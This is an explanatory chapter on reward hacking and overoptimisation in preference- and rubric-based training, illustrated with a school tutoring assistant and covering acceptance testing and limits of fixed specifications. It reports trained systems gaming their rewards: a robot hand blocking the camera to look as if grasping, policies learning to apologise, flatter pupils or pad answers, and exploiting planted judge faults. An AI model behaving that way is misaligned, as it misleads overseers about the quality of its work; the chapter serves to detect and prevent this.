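For the tutoring assistant, the school is better placed than the developer to decide who gets seats on the panel, because it answers to parents and pupils. It could review the seats each year. Gordon and colleagues' software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one class teacher with a parent would reverse the verdict on a reply, the developer should take that reply to the school instead of letting the panel's make-up settle it.

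## Testing whether the trained system does what stakeholders meant

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked to people watching the clips as if it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

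Testing the reward model on more choices by the same people would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would have made the same mistake from the same camera angle. Similarly, a teacher who reads a tutoring reply on its own may approve a hint that sounds good but doesn't help the pupil. The developer can ask her to judge the reply first, then show her what the pupil wrote next and record whether she changes her mind.

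A reward model can also fail even when people's judgements are sound, because training moves the policy away from the replies they judged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. If only one reply in fifty contains an apology, the reward model will still agree with people's choices almost as often as it would without this fault. But a policy trained on the score can learn to apologise in every reply.

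*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged by style would have thought the model was improving.

### When more training makes the replies worse

Overoptimisation occurs when a system's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. They needed more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the small models and used the large one to measure the true score.

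One of their methods, best-of-*n*, has the policy write *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The true score followed the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The first term is the early gain, and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

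| Replies to choose from | Distance from the original policy, *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing, though that figure comes from GPT-3-generation models. The penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given distance.

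*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which do not use a separate reward model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the problem by doing without one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. It is roughly proportional to

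√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the policy may diverge from the original. Further training helps until *K* reaches about log *M*, after which only more comparisons help. They help slowly, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises √log *M* by about 15%. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely, although log *M* without the square root sometimes fitted about as well. A model supplied the judgements, and all the comparisons were between outputs of the original policy. The experiments therefore do not show how much a teacher could add by judging the trained policy's outputs.

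A developer also cannot count on the reward model with the best test result to produce the best policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on judge models that reason before answering. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat judges that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train policies. One possible reason comes from *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, in which a good overall result hid errors on the cases that training made more common.

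The timing of reward hacking is hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a judge model, such as a bonus for replies that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the policy began exploiting the fault between steps 68 and 478 of training. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good replies than in bad ones. In tutoring, length and encouragement could well be such features. In the other two experiments, the policy never exploited the fault, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. Finding no reward hacking early in training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be free of it.

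### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

When a policy trained with a rubric gets worse, either the judge model misapplied the criteria or the criteria left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) with a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference indicates |
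|---|---|---|
| The training judge and the panel, both using the rubric | The replies and the rubric | Errors by the training judge |
| The panel with the rubric and without it | The replies and the strength of the judges | Gaps in the rubric |

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three members of a panel said the model had not met.

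| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

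The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was merely on the right topic. For example, if a tutoring criterion is "says what the pupil did and asks a question", a judge may pass a reply that only asks a question. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting two-part criteria is therefore worth trying even with a strong judge.

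Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the likelihood stopped rising at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept climbing.

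Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

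The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer can be bloated or misleading.

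This evidence is correlational, and nobody has retrained the policy with more weight on absence criteria to see whether the problem goes away. Models did all the grading, and human graders might object less to the long answers. But the panel's two verdicts came from equally strong judges reading the same answers, so weak judging cannot explain the reversal.

The tutoring rubric has the same weakness. Its three criteria reward saying what the pupil did, acknowledging the attempt and leaving the last step to the pupil. A reply that does all three and then adds four paragraphs about fractions still gets full marks. The developer could add a criterion that deducts marks for anything the pupil does not need for the next step.

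### Attacking a rubric before training

Two systems from October 2026 look for such gaps before a policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, in which one language model tries to write a bad reply that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a judge gives the reply full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria have been kept. In one example, an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks because the rubric checked only whether it named Paris as the capital of France.

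Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses, measuring how often the better response scored higher.

| Rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor, describing possible defects without writing a bad reply | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, writing replies without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
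| RubricArmor, complete | 77.09% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little, so most of the gain depended on writing bad replies and confirming their defects. The rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 in one set of tests. As a training reward, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor.

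*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) starts from five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps by writing deliberately poor responses that the rubric might miss, and by writing responses meant to satisfy every criterion and checking what they still lack. Finally, it removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can meet.

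Scores from Rubricon's rubrics had an average rank correlation of 0.428 with scores from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. In the first round of changes, the deliberately poor responses produced the largest single improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388. A model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than a model trained with rubrics from the best alternative.

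That training result is weaker evidence of better replies than it looks, because a policy could raise its score by saying more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics rewards replies for including content. RubricArmor's length-corrected results are better evidence that the replies improved. Rubricon matched human preferences on 59.8% of pairs and the next-best method on 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

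Both systems use language models to decide what counts as a defect, so they can miss defects that only a teacher would recognise. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics. The developer can also show the teacher the attacking replies. Suppose one reads, "Good try! You added the tops and then the bottoms. What could you do next?" It meets all three tutoring criteria, but the teacher would not send it because the question gives the pupil nothing to work with. She might then suggest a new criterion, that the question must point to something the pupil can check. She had probably never needed to state this because no teacher she knows writes questions like that.

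### An acceptance procedure

Stakeholders have to judge what the trained system does, however good the training signal was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail. The developer of the tutoring assistant could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, set aside some of the teacher's judgements. Divide them by pupil message, so that no message appears in both the training data and the test.
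2. Write down what counts as a pass, for example that she prefers the new version to the old one and that no serious failure occurs in any group of cases.
3. After training, have the policy reply to messages that neither it nor the reward model has seen.
4. Have the teacher judge these replies blind, mixed with replies from the previous version and from other teachers. She should not see who or what wrote a reply, or its score.
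5. Include cases for each purpose she listed when explaining her requirements, such as those of pupils who mistyped or were too upset to think.
6. Compare her choices with the reward model's, and read the replies with the highest scores whatever she chose.
7. Repeat the test after every update to the model, the prompt, the rubric or the judge, since an update can also break requirements that nobody stated.

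The developer also has to choose how many cases to test for each purpose. If the assistant handles 20 cases of upset pupils without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A school might accept 20 cases for mistyped answers but want 299 without a failure for danger alerts, which would show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The teacher should also regrade a few old replies in each test, because her criteria may have changed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends versioning the rubric and prompts together with the reward model, and tracking replies that get unusually high scores but do poorly on independent checks. Between full tests, the developer could send the teacher a few of these replies each week.

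### When agreement falls from 82% to 60%

Suppose the developer has set aside 200 of the teacher's comparisons between replies from the original policy. The reward model's ranking matches hers in 164 of them, or 82%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. The developer then trains the policy, has it write two replies to each of 200 new messages, and asks the teacher to choose between each pair. The reward model's ranking matches only 120 of her choices, or 60%, plus or minus about 7 points. These numbers are invented.

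The drop is 22 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31, so chance does not explain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of difference the reward-model generalisation gap. But the trained policy's two replies may be so alike that the teacher is choosing almost at random, which no reward model could predict. That possibility has to be ruled out before attributing the drop to a fault in the reward model.

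The developer therefore has her repeat 50 of the new pairs some weeks later, and she makes the same choice in 41 of them (82%). This implies that she picks the reply she prefers about 90% of the time, so a perfect reward model would agree with about 90% of her choices. The actual reward model agrees with only 60%.

Despite this result, the assistant may still be better than it was before training, because a policy can improve a good deal before the reward model stops being useful. To check, the teacher compares the trained policy with the original on 100 messages, without knowing which is which. She prefers the trained one 44 times, which is no improvement. She then compares the original with a version saved a quarter of the way through training, and prefers the saved version 66 times. The developer stops training on the current reward model and keeps the saved version as the best candidate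 so far.

Next, the developer and the teacher read the 80 pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the teacher. In 52 of them, the reward model gave the higher score to the reply with more praise. To check whether praise is the cause, the developer adds a sentence of praise to 50 other replies, and the score rises for 46. The original policy seldom praised pupils at length, so the teacher's earlier comparisons had never shown that she dislikes it.

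She can state this part of the requirement, so the developer adds a criterion against praise that is not about the pupil's work. She also judges 400 new pairs from the trained and saved versions, including many in which the reply with less praise is more useful. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides evidence on how to use these judgements. In that study, the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy was repeated four times, again with a large reward model in place of people.

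| Decision | What worked best | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to fit | All of them, old and new | Using only the latest round, or a sample of all rounds, gave lower true scores |
| Where to restart the policy | From the original policy | Policies that had learned to exploit the reward model were hard to correct |

The developer should therefore fit a new reward model to all the comparisons and train the original policy again, instead of trying to repair the policy that learned to flatter. The developer can add the 200 pairs from the failed test to the training data. The next test then needs 200 new messages, because the old ones have influenced the reward model and the rubric.

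### Whether every fixed specification must fail

If each round of training exposes new gaps, the problem may be using a fixed specification at all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to legal contracts, which can seldom cover every situation, and argues that a perfect reward is usually impossible too. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three claims from philosophy to argue more broadly that no fixed encoding of human values is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous.

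- Facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose. The same click could express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single score can represent them all.
- A system that many people use changes the world, and with it the meaning of the words in its specification.

Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem relies on something that another of the claims rules out. For example, collecting more choices does not help if they reflect conflicting values. The problems become inescapable when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Reward hacking is then to be expected, because training takes the policy into situations that the frozen reward model does not cover.

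*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result. It assumes that a person cares about several qualities, that improving some eventually requires reducing others, and that the system's goal includes only some of them. In one of the paper's examples, four qualities matter equally and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table applies that limit to invented starting values, for a system that maximises two of the qualities.

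| Stage | Each measured quality | Each unmeasured quality | Total for the two measured | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person gains at first but ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss has no limit if the unmeasured qualities can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the fall. They also showed that, at least in theory, a person who regularly revises the goal in light of the current state can end up better off. These results support Spizzirri's worry about fixed goals, but suggest that revising the goals at intervals may be enough.

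Spizzirri disagrees with that last point, arguing that retraining on new judgements only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system optimises against until the next arrives. Avoiding this would require values that form and change through the system's continuing interaction with people, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

Wolf and colleagues ran the best experimental test of continued elicitation so far, and its results partly support each side. Overoptimisation shrank with every round, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The simulated judge's standards were fixed and consistent, so the experiment tested only whether new judgements can keep up with a changing policy, not the claims about conflicting values or changing meanings.

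Those claims are weaker for requirements than for values in general. A teacher can report whether she would send a reply, because that is a fact about her. The gap between what is and what ought to be arises when someone asks whether her standard is good for pupils, which no number of her judgements can settle. Stakeholders do conflict, but a school can decide between them openly, though whoever loses will be somewhat worse off.

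Changing meanings are a practical problem even for a tutor. Suppose pupils discover that typing "I'm stupid" gets them a worked sum. The message then no longer shows that a pupil is upset, and the teacher's old judgements about it become misleading. A teacher who reads recent conversations and explains her choices can introduce a new distinction, between pupils who are upset and pupils who want the answer, which the developer can add to the rubric. Spizzirri argues that new preference data would not help because people express it in the old terms, but that is true if the developer only collects more clicks.

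The assistant will still train against a fixed target between her sessions. How much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimises and how much damage the system can do before someone checks it again. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring, and a school's tutoring assistant can meet that description if teachers keep testing it. The argument against fixed specifications is much stronger for a system that acts on its own, faster than people can review what it does.
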